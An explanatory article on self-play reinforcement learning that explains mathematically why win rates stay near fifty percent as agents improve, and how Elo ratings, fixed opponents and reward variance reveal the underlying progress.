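# Flat win rates and growing strength in self-play training

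## What self-play is and how its progress is measured

Self-play is a way of training an AI system against its current self or an earlier version of itself. Researchers have used it mostly for games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random moves and within a day was beating a champion chess program, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, went from random play to beating the human world champions in ten months, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

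A self-play system wins about fifty percent of its games against itself both on the first day of training, when it moves at random, and on the last day, when it can beat champions. Someone who saw only a chart of this win rate might reasonably conclude that training had achieved nothing or had finished long ago.

### The basic terms

The systems above learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and learn from the resulting scores. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that repeatedly acts on an environment and uses the environment's response to choose its next action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that output a probability for each action available to the player. A reward is a number that scores what happened,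 and training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected total reward. In chess, the reward can be just +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no rewards during the game to indicate which moves were good.

In each round of training, the current policy plays a batch of games, and the learning algorithm uses the results to compute the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. The slightly changed policy then plays the next batch. Policy-gradient methods, which trained OpenAI Five and many other game players, make an action more probable if it turned out better than the average expected in that situation and less probable if it turned out worse. The difference between the outcome and that average is called the action's advantage.

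Self-play is simplest in a symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. *ELO Rating System*, a page of the game-engine company Unity's training manual, gives the example of tennis, where whoever wins the point gets +1 and the opponent gets −1. Chess also fits if one ignores who moves first. Because the two sides are alike, a single policy can play both. Murphy's method is to turn the board around, so that the opponent's pieces appear where the agent's own would be, and then use the same network to choose a move.

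From the point of view of one player, the other player is now just part of the environment. Murphy writes this as a formula for how the game moves from one position to the next (the notation here is slightly simplified):

p^π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | ψ(s)) · p(s′ | s, a, b)

Here s is the position, a is the agent's move, b is the opponent's reply, ψ is the operation that turns the board around, and π is the policy. The left-hand side is the probability of reaching position s′, which is a sum over the opponent's possible replies, each weighted by how likely the opponent is to make it. The policy being trained, π, appears on the right-hand side as part of the environment, so every update to it also changes the opponent and therefore the difficulty of the task.

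When an agent trains against an opponent that never learns, its task stays the same throughout training. Balla, Long and colleagues (2024) note in *PyTAG* that a fixed, hand-written opponent is effectively part of the environment, so training against it is ordinary single-agent learning. They had earlier trained agents for tabletop games this way, but moved to self-play because an agent may learn to exploit that one opponent without learning the game.

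Real systems often mix current and older opponents, though AlphaZero generated its training games with the latest network on both sides. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 percent of games and older versions in the rest. Balla and colleagues kept the last ten saved copies as opponents and picked the newest half the time. An improving agent should win somewhat more than half its games against an older copy, so its win rate need not be exactly 50 percent, but it stays near 50 percent as long as the opponents are recent.

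### Measuring strength when the opponent moves

Balla and colleagues plotted win rates during self-play and found that in most of their games the rate stayed close to fifty percent. They concluded that win rates alone give "little insight" into how the agents improve. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell to nearly zero as the agents got better, because competent players draw. Counting a draw as half a win brings the rate back to about fifty percent, but the curve is still a poor guide to skill.

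The Unity manual gives developers much the same advice. In adversarial games, it explains, the cumulative reward depends on the skill of the opponent and may not be a meaningful measure of progress. It recommends an Elo rating, a strength score that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, in which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

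R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and A should win about 76 percent of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would not change them.

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. A player's new rating is R′ = R + K(y − e), where R is the old rating, y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, e is the player's predicted probability of winning, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. In Unity's example, two agents start at 1200 with K = 16. The winner rises to 1208 and the loser drops to 1192.

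The two ratings in that example still add up to 2400. If both agents are copies of the same improving network, they keep trading points around 1200 however good they become, and the Elo curve is as flat as the win rate. For a rating to show progress, some of the opponents must not change. These are usually frozen versions, which are saved copies of the agent that no longer learn. OpenAI rated its Dota 2 agents against 83 such reference players, whose scores ran from 0 for random play to 254 for the version that beat the world champions, and it held the reference scores constant while updating the new agent's score. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), separate evaluator programs similarly play the latest network against a pool of its predecessors during training.

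OpenAI's scores were in TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a system that stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system also models draws explicitly and can work out individual skills from the results of team games or games with more than two sides.

Herbrich and colleagues built their rating system to match human players on Microsoft's Xbox Live service. Good matchmaking gives everyone an even game, so their evaluation treats a fifty percent win rate as optimal and counts departures from it against the system. With perfect matchmaking, a beginner and an expert would both win half their games. A player who improved for years would meet tougher opponents and keep the same win rate, much as an agent's win rate can stay flat in self-play while it grows stronger.

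Ratings also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports Elo scores only as supplementary information because they are highly sensitive to which players are in the pool. Adding redundant or biased players can shift the scores even when some ratings are held fixed. Ratings also depend on K, which sets how much each game changes them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rates an agent for an online strategy game against thousands of other players. The lower bound on the agent's lead is +66 points with K = 10 and −102 points with K = 40, because a large K lets the last few games dominate a rating. A single score also assumes that players can be ranked in one order. In a cyclic game, where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings can fit the results.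 These problems are reasons to look at the games behind a rating and to use several kinds of opponent. The raw win rate is still not a good alternative, because it has no fixed point of comparison.

### Reward, signal and strength

Much of the confusion about flat curves comes from running together quantities that the same training run produces side by side.

The training reward, which is the curve most people watch, is the score the learning algorithm receives, averaged over recent games or tasks. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no draws, a win rate of p gives an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is zero at fifty percent. The reward is therefore flat exactly when the win rate is flat.

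The learning signal is whatever in the training data produces a non-zero gradient. It comes from differences between games or between moves, which an average doesn't show. For example, a batch of 1,000 games with 500 wins and 500 losses has an average reward of zero, but some moves in it will have led to wins more often than their alternatives, and the algorithm can learn from that.

An agent's strength has to be measured with an outside test whose difficulty does not change as the agent does, such as a fixed opponent, human players or a benchmark. The results are normally not used for training. Balla and colleagues used their evaluation games only to estimate performance. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which applies self-play to simulated badminton, states that its ratings against a fixed pool summarise the results in retrospect and are not a training reward.

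An agent can have a non-zero gradient and still get no stronger, for instance by cycling through the same strategies in a cyclic game. So neither a non-zero learning signal nor a flat reward is enough to tell whether the agent is improving.

### The inference in question

The inference to test is that a flat reward means optimization has stopped. People who draw this inference seldom say whether they mean that the gradient has vanished and the policy no longer changes, or that the policy still changes but no longer improves.

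On a task of fixed difficulty, it is reasonable to infer from a flat reward curve that learning has stopped. Suppose a robot arm is learning to put a peg in a hole, and its reward is the share of attempts that succeed. Because the hole stays the same, the training reward also serves as an outside measure of the arm's skill. If the reward climbs from 10 percent to 98 percent and stays there, the arm has more or less learned the task. The reward is then saturated, meaning that it is flat because it is at or near its maximum. If it stalls at 40 percent, the arm is probably stuck. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about single-agent training. The task description limits the skills an agent can learn, and once the agent has solved the task "there is little room to improve". Most people who read training curves learned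 to do so on tasks like this.

In self-play, the difficulty of the task changes as the opponent learns, but people still tend to read reward curves as if it were fixed. Baker and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams, in a world of movable boxes and ramps. They caution that reward is an insufficient measure in such settings, because it is "ambiguous in indicating whether agents are improving evenly or have stagnated". The reward curve looks the same whether both sides are improving at the same rate or both have stopped learning. They consider Elo and TrueSkill ratings more reliable for telling these cases apart, though a rating does not show whether an agent has learned a new skill or improved an old one.

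Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek, an asymmetric game in which hiders and seekers have different jobs. Reward changed a good deal during training, but the changes were a poor guide to skill. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered a new defence late in training, probably because small teams often lacked the time to carry it out. Baker and colleagues also tested the agents on tasks outside the game. The agents got better at memory tasks as training went on, but their results on object-manipulation tasks were unrelated to how far they had advanced in hide-and-seek.

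### Why it matters for safety

A flat curve can lead people to believe that training no longer changes a system. They may then test a version from the start of the plateau for dangerous abilities and release one from the end, assuming the two are much the same. They may also watch a run less closely once the curve has levelled off. Whether this is safe depends on what the reward was measuring, and people can't tell that from the reward curve alone.

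The hide-and-seek experiment is a harmless example of how such a belief can fail. After roughly 110 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away from their shelter. This seemed to deprive the seekers of their only tool, and the researchers thought they had seen the last new strategy. From their account, they seem to have concluded this from the logic of the game, not from a flat reward. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, exploiting a quirk in the simulator that let an agent move itself while standing on the object it was holding.

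## Why the average reward stays fixed while the policy still gets a gradient

The average reward in self-play stays flat because of a symmetry in the game. The gradient can still be nonzero because it measures how one player's score would change if that player changed and the opponent stayed the same.

### A game as a function of two agents

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats a game as a function that takes two agents and returns a number. Each agent is a full set of network parameters, so the function covers both the rules of the game and how each network picks its moves. Let f(θ, φ) be the expected reward of an agent with parameters θ against one with parameters φ. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, f is the probability that θ wins minus the probability that it loses.

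In a symmetric zero-sum game, swapping the agents flips the sign:

f(θ, φ) = −f(φ, θ)

Mathematicians call such a function antisymmetric. If θ beats φ in 70 percent of games and loses the rest, then f(θ, φ) is 0.4 and f(φ, θ) is −0.4.

Now let the agent play itself, by putting θ in both places. The equation becomes f(θ, θ) = −f(θ, θ). Zero is the only number that equals its own negative, so

f(θ, θ) = 0 for every θ.

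This argument holds however well θ plays. A chart of only one side's results will fluctuate slightly, since the win rate over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging both sides' results removes this fluctuation, because the two results in each game add up to zero.

### Two derivatives

Because f(θ, θ) is zero everywhere, its derivative is also zero everywhere. But θ appears in it twice, once as the player and once as the opponent, and one can vary each separately. Write ∂₁f for the derivative with respect to the first agent while the second stays fixed, and ∂₂f for the derivative with respect to the second while the first stays fixed. By the chain rule, the total derivative is the sum of these two partial derivatives:

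d/dθ f(θ, θ) = ∂₁f(θ, θ) + ∂₂f(θ, θ) = 0

and therefore

∂₁f(θ, θ) = −∂₂f(θ, θ).

The left-hand side is what the agent would gain from a small change if only it made the change. The right-hand side is what the agent would lose if only its opponent made the same change. The gain and the loss can both be large, but they are equal and cancel out. In a network with millions of parameters, the equation holds for the derivative with respect to each parameter.

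Self-play follows ∂₁f, the gradient of f with respect to its first argument, with the opponent held fixed during each step. In Balduzzi and colleagues' version, the algorithm searches at each step for a new agent that does better against the current one, then uses the new agent as the next opponent.

The same thing happens when a single network plays both sides. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models by self-play on text games. In each update, each side in turn is the learner and plays against a copy of the current policy "through which no gradient is taken". The objective is defined separately for each side because the reward averaged over both sides is always zero, which leaves nothing to maximise. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for any number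 of players sharing one network. On average, pooling all the players' experience gives the same gradient (∂₁f in the notation above) as picking one player at random and improving its reward while everyone else keeps the current policy.

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) use the total derivative to train agents that cooperate in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain at once. They differentiate an agent's self-play reward through both roles, and prove that in a symmetric game this amounts to maximising the two players' combined reward. In a zero-sum game the combined reward cannot change, and they show that the gradient is exactly zero. An algorithm that followed the total derivative to raise the average reward on a self-play chart would therefore never change the policy.

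Anyone who reads a flat self-play reward as a vanished gradient is mistaking f(θ, θ), the value on the chart, for the quantity the algorithm is designed to increase.

### An example with one number

Suppose an agent has a single parameter, its skill s, and its opponent has skill t. Let the probability that the agent wins be

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t)).

This is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of skill worth about 174 Elo points. The derivative of P with respect to s is P(1 − P). When the skills are equal, P is 0.5, so the derivative is 0.25 with respect to s and −0.25 with respect to t, and the two cancel.

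If training raises s by 0.1 while t stays fixed, the agent's chance of winning rises to about 52.5 percent. The opponent then becomes a copy of the improved agent, which raises t by 0.1 and returns the chance to 50 percent. As with Elo ratings, the chance of winning depends only on the difference in skill, so its slope with respect to s is 0.25 between equal players at any level.

Against a fixed opponent, by contrast, an agent that is five units ahead wins 99.3 percent of its games, and the slope has dropped to about 0.0066, less than a thirtieth of its value at equal skill. In this model, the slope is steepest at a win rate of fifty percent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in any game that follows Elo's model, the gradient always points in the direction that raises the agent's rating fastest, but its length depends on the gap between the players and nearly vanishes against a much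 weaker opponent. Training against a sequence of ever stronger opponents avoids this.

The example assumes that one number captures an agent's strength. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if the expected result is the difference between the agents' ratings, f(θ, φ) = s(θ) − s(φ). In that case ∂₁f is the gradient of s(θ), whoever the opponent is, so self-play raises a real measure of strength that the win-rate chart doesn't show. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some agents are offset by losses against others. Few games are purely one or the other. Where the cyclic part matters, an update that helps the agent beat its current opponent may make it lose to earlier ones.

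### One network on both sides

Every decisive game produces one reward of +1 and one of −1, and in self-play both go to the same network. The two updates don't cancel, because the rewards apply to different moves.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, who train language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, write the gradient for a shared network as a sum over the two roles. Slightly simplified, it is the average over games of

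R₀ · Σ ∇log π(moves of player 0) + R₁ · Σ ∇log π(moves of player 1), where R₁ = −R₀.

Here ∇log π(move) is the parameter change that makes the move more probable. It is multiplied by +1 for the winner's moves and −1 for the loser's, so the winner's moves become more probable and the loser's less probable, and both changes favour the play that won.

In a symmetric game, the first sum averages to ∂₁f(θ, θ) and the second to −∂₂f(θ, θ), where the minus sign comes from R₁ = −R₀. These two terms are equal, so both roles contribute equally and the total is 2∂₁f(θ, θ).

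In a simple game, each player secretly picks A or B. A beats B, and equal picks are a draw. The network picks A with probability q, which depends on a single parameter through the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula. This makes ∇log π equal to 1 − q for picking A and −q for picking B. Draws have a reward of zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. In a decisive game, the winner picked A and contributes +1 × (1 − q), while the loser picked B and contributes −1 × (−q) = q. These sum to 1, so every decisive game pushes the network towards A. At q = 0.5, half the games are decisive, so the average gradient is 0.5 per game even though the average reward is zero.

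If a programmer mistakenly multiplies the gradient terms for both players' moves by player 0's reward, a game contributes (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, when player 0 wins and 2q − 1 when player 0 loses. The two cases are equally common, so the code's estimate, which is of the total derivative, averages zero and the network learns nothing.

The terms can also cancel when a single answer is scored for both players. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that reads a table of payoffs and writes one answer containing a strategy for each side. Suppose the trainer scores that answer twice, with reward r for the first player and −r for the second, and puts both scores into the same comparison group. Both rewards then multiply the same ∇log π(answer), so the sum is zero in every batch, not just on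 average. Nie and colleagues prove this for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares a group of sampled answers with the group's average. Any remaining gradient would come from a separate penalty for moving away from a reference model, if the trainer uses one. They avoid the problem by rewarding each answer for how close its strategies are to an equilibrium. They also note that the result does not apply when the players are separate copies of the policy.

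A training run with this fault has the same average reward of zero as a healthy one.

### What the spread of the rewards shows

The spread of the rewards around their average is more informative than the average itself. If an agent wins with probability p and there are no draws, its average reward is 2p − 1, as before. The square of the reward is always 1, so the variance is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

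This quantity is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the agent always wins or always loses. In the one-number example, the slope P(1 − P) is a quarter of that quantity.

| Win probability | Average reward | Reward variance | Slope in the one-number example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

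An agent that trains against a fixed opponent moves down this table as it improves. In self-play, it stays in the top row.

Variance matters because a policy-gradient method learns by comparing outcomes. If every outcome is the same, no move looks better than any other. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turn this into a theorem about a model that answers a prompt and receives a reward:

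size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model might give. If σ is a tenth as large, the upper limit on the gradient is about a fifth as large. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the limit applies whether the model is failing or succeeding.

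In three of the seven text-generation datasets in a public benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many prompts for which nearly all of the model's answers earned about the same poor reward. Reinforcement learning did little to improve these answers. Because the reward is flat on such prompts, the gradient is close to zero, even though the model still has a lot to learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 follow-up by Razin, Wang and colleagues, shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. A variance a thousand times smaller therefore raises this lower limit on training time tenfold.

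However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so the gradient must be small when the variance is small but can also be small when the variance is large. If a coin toss decides the game, p is 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, when both players choose each move a third of the time, the reward has a variance of two thirds, but the gradient is zero because every move does equally well on average. A fifty percent win rate therefore allows a strong learning signal but does not prove that there is one. The table shows a simple relationship between slope and variance because the Elo model assumes that skill determines the odds.

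The 2025 paper also warns against confusing the variance of the reward with the variance of the gradient estimate, which is noise. After a win, the algorithm makes all of the winner's moves more probable, including the blunders, and it takes many games for the good moves to gain more probability than the bad ones. Rewards vary most when two agents are evenly matched, but a single result may still give little information about any one move.

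### How AlphaZero gets its signal

AlphaZero, the chess program from the previous section, learns from a search through possible continuations instead of weighting its moves by the result of the game. The method comes from AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor for Go, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

For each position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction v of the final result. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of positions, favouring moves that have scored well so far, that have a high probability under p, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates its estimates for the moves that led there. AlphaGo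 Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during its first training run. After the search, the program converts the number of visits to each move into probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move.

The search probabilities are usually much better than the network's own, so the network can keep improving by imitating them. Silver and colleagues call the search "a powerful policy improvement operator". At the end of their longer training run, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search.

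Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures the network's error. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero use the same formula:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting z, the result of the game. The second term, −πᵀ log p, shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third term penalizes large parameters, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

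The second term improves the network's choice of moves. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.2 and move B 0.8, but the search visits A 1,200 times and B 400 times. Then π is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the term equals about 1.26. Training raises the network's probability for A, whether or not the player wins this game. The first term helps indirectly, since better predictions make the next search more accurate. The loss does not include the average reward. Any game with a winner supplies some positions where the player to move went on to win and others where the player to move went on to lose, and the network is trained to tell them apart.

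This loss is not a good measure of strength either. In the example, the second term would still be about 0.56 if the network matched the search perfectly, and this minimum changes whenever the search probabilities do.

AlphaZero's method is closely related to policy gradients. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search's visit counts approximate the policy that maximizes expected estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the network's current probabilities. The penalty weakens as the search runs longer. The search therefore improves the policy in the current position, and AlphaZero then trains the network to match the improved policy. This update does not follow ∂₁f exactly, because the search also looks for good replies by the opponent. But as with policy gradients, the training signal comes from comparing moves, and the even split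 of wins does not affect it.

The search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), and those estimates can be slow to learn because the program collects far fewer independent game results than search targets. With few simulations, AlphaZero may not improve the policy at all. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason for a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero. If the search only returns the probabilities the network already had, the second term has no gradient, but the games would still split evenly between the two sides.

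### Where the symmetry is imperfect

Chess is not quite symmetric, because White moves first. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that White scored 54.1 percent in AlphaZero's self-play games at the end of training, counting a draw as half a win. White scored 51.8 percent when the trained program had one second per move, and 50.8 percent when it had a minute. The same network played both colours, so these scores reflect the game and the conditions of play, not a difference in strength between the players.

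Drawing lots for colours restores the symmetry. If g(θ, φ) is the expected reward of θ as White against φ as Black, then the expected reward with random colours is

f(θ, φ) = ½ [g(θ, φ) − g(φ, θ)],

which changes sign when the agents swap places. Vadori and colleagues compare this to a contest in which two people submit chess algorithms and a coin toss decides who plays White. The average over both colours therefore stays at zero, although White's own curve may rise or fall during training.

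The learning algorithm still has to allow for the first-move advantage, or it will credit White's moves for wins that came from moving first. Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of the reward for each role and subtract it from each result. Suppose the first player wins 60 percent of games, so its average reward is 0.2. A win then counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2, while for the second player a win counts as +1.2 and a loss as −0.8. Subtracting such a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient and, as Li and colleagues note, does not bias it as long as the baseline does not depend on the moves in that game.

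Draws leave the average reward at zero but reduce the variance of the reward. If a fraction d of games are draws and the agent plays each colour equally often, the variance is 1 − d. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) measured draws between copies of the chess program Stockfish at limited strength. As the strength setting rose from 1320 to 2000 and then 2500, draws rose from 1.1 percent of games to 12.8 and then 16.2 percent, which would lower the variance from 0.99 to 0.87 and then 0.84. A second study with different hardware and newly written game code did not reproduce the pattern, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But Silver and colleagues mention in the AlphaZero paper that many experts believe perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, two nearly perfect players would draw almost every game, and a method that learns only from results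 would have almost nothing to learn from, which would be visible in the draw rate but not in the average reward.

The derivation fails when the two sides have different roles and different networks, as the hiders and seekers could. The same θ can't go in both places, so nothing forces either side's reward to be zero. In a zero-sum game the two rewards still add up to zero, but one side can earn more than the other. For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues exclude generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to detect them as fakes. If the reward in such a game is flat, the two sides' changes happen to balance out.

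### When the gradient itself vanishes

Self-play has no gradient to follow at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy while the other keeps the same one. No small change to the first agent can raise its reward there, so ∂₁f(θ, θ) is zero. *Inverse-Weighted Survival Games* (2021), which uses a game between two models to analyse survival data, states that the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters must be zero at an equilibrium. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that a point with zero gradient is a local equilibrium if it also meets a stability condition. A local equilibrium rules out only small improvements, so a very different strategy might still win.

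Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium depends on the game. Murphy notes that researchers can prove convergence for zero-sum games in which both players see everything, such as chess, but that self-play can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. Vadori and colleagues prove convergence under a different condition. They assume that the game has a bounded measure of skill, and that a new policy that beats the current one by more than some margin is more skilled by at least a fixed amount. Because skill is bounded, this can happen only finitely many times before no policy can beat the current one by more than the margin.

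The game with picks A and B has such an end point. Its only equilibrium is for both players to always pick A, and the average push towards A is 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.5 the push is 0.5, its maximum. At q = 0.99 it is about 0.02, because in nearly every game both players pick A and draw. The average reward is zero at both values of q.

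## How much strength a win rate near fifty percent can hide

A single update usually makes an agent only slightly better, so its win rate is close to fifty percent even against the previous version. Over many updates, these small gains can add up to a very large difference in strength.

### Small edges add up

If each update gains 10 Elo points, the Elo formula gives the new version a 51.4 percent chance of beating the previous one. After 100 such updates, the agent is 1,000 points ahead of the first version and should beat it 99.7 percent of the time.

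Small advantages compound in Elo's model because odds multiply. A 51.4 percent chance of winning means odds of about 1.059 to 1. If each version beats the one before it at those odds, its odds are 1.059 squared to 1 against the version two steps back, and about 316 to 1 against the version a hundred steps back.

Near a win rate of fifty percent, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so a player that wins 51 percent of its games leads by about 7 points, and one that wins 55 percent leads by about 35. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a new one reached 55 percent against it. Thirty such replacements in a row would add up to more than 1,000 points.

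Ten points per update is a high estimate for a large run. The runs in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* lasted at least 39,000 rounds of training. If a run of 40,000 rounds gained 2,000 Elo points, the average gain would be 0.05 points per round, and each new version would beat the previous one 50.007 percent of the time.

### How the opponent changes the logged number

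The win rate in a training log depends on which opponents the agent faced. The table shows the win rates that a log would contain for an agent that gains exactly 10 Elo points per update. In the mixture, the agent plays 80 percent of its games against its current copy and 20 percent against versions about seven updates old, which it beats 60 percent of the time. The 80/20 split matches OpenAI Five's, but the 60 percent is invented.

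| Opponent | Win rate after 10 updates | After 50 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Version one update old | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Version five updates old | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Mixture | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| First version, frozen | 64.0% | 94.7% | 99.7% |

The Generals.io agent trained only against its current copy, so its expected win rate in training never changed. It then won 82.5 percent of 1,147 rated games on the game's public ladder.

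An agent's win rate against a version of itself from a few updates ago shows how fast it is improving. An agent that gains 20 Elo points per update would beat its five-update-old self 64 percent of the time. If it stopped improving, that rate would fall to 50 percent within five updates. A flat line at 57 percent means steady progress. A line that falls from 57 towards 50 percent usually means that progress is slowing, although it can look as if the agent is getting worse.

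The win rate from the mixture of opponents is harder to interpret. The agent plays 80 percent of its games against its current copy and wins half of them. It plays the other 20 percent against older versions and wins 60 percent of those, so its overall win rate is 52 percent. That converts to an Elo lead of 14 points, but the agent has no lead over its current copy and a lead of about 70 points over the older versions. Even if it beat the older versions every time, its overall win rate would be only 60 percent.

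The win rate also depends on the training settings. If half the games were against older versions instead of a fifth, the same agent would win 55 percent. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes two of these settings, the share of games against the latest version and the number of training steps between saved opponents. Longer gaps between saves usually make the opponents older and weaker, which raises the win rate.

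Some projects change the mixture of opponents during a run. Halfway through training, *ShuttleArena* switched from a pool that favoured recent versions to one with 70 percent older versions, 15 percent recent ones, 5 percent the newest and 10 percent hand-written opponents. A switch like this can make the win rate jump without any change in the agent.

An agent's win rate against a frozen early version rises at first, then levels off near 100 percent. After 200 updates, the agent in the table would be 2,000 points ahead of the first version and would beat it 99.999 percent of the time. Its win rate would look flat throughout the second half of training, even though it gained as many points then as in the first half. Developers therefore need to add stronger fixed opponents as the agent improves.

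*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* reports the sum of the latest network's win rates against each earlier network in a pool, with each rate taken over the last ten games. This sum rose in a nearly straight line, which the researchers took as a sign of steady improvement. But if such a pool keeps growing, an agent that has stopped improving will still add about half a point for each new copy of itself, so one has to look at how steep the line is. The network also reached a rank of 5-dan against human players online, which was outside evidence of its strength.

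### How many games it takes to see a gain

Even when the log does contain a small edge, random variation can drown it out. To distinguish a win rate from fifty percent with 95 percent confidence, the number of games must be about

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance from one half, 0.25 is the variance of a single game scored as 1 or 0, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of a 95 percent interval. For a win rate of 51 percent, d is 0.01 and n is about 9,600.

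| Elo lead | Win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.14% | 464,000 |
| 7 | 51% | 9,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 35 | 55% | 380 |
| 100 | 64% | 50 |

With these numbers of games, a test would still miss a real gain about half the time, because the measured win rate is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Detecting the gain four times out of five takes about twice as many games.

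If each point on a chart averages 1,000 games, its standard error is 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1.4 points that a gain of 10 Elo adds to the win rate. One update's progress would be hard to distinguish from noise even if the opponent were the previous version.

The number of games needed falls with the square of the gap, so comparing versions that are far apart takes far fewer games. The combined gain from ten updates at 10 points each takes about 50 games to detect, while the gain from a single update takes 4,600. Logging results separately for each kind of opponent also reduces the number of games needed. In the mixture above, distinguishing an overall win rate of 52 percent from 50 takes 2,400 games. Distinguishing a 60 percent win rate against older versions from 50 takes only 96 games against them, which the agent will have played after about 480 games in total.

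Published comparisons often use too few games to detect small gains. *ShuttleArena* played 200 rallies per pair of versions, so each measured win rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, or about 50 Elo points. It therefore bases its conclusions on large and persistent differences across many opponents.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared three versions from late in a training run by playing 100 games with each against a fixed setting of Stockfish. When the program used 64 searches per move, its score rose from 31 percent for the earliest version to 33 percent for the latest, a gain of 16 Elo points. With 400 searches per move, against a stronger setting of Stockfish, the score fell from 51.5 to 44 percent, a loss of 52 points. Each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither change is good evidence that the program got better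 or worse. The paper concludes that further training was bringing diminishing returns but does not rule out more improvement.

Playing more games can show whether a small advantage is real. The Generals.io researchers tested whether averaging the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds gave a better player than using the latest parameters alone. Late in training, the averaged version was 32 Elo points ahead, a win rate of about 54.6 percent. In a single match of 500 games, that is barely distinguishable from an even result. They played 500 games in each of three runs, and the combined 1,500 games left little doubt that the averaged version was stronger.

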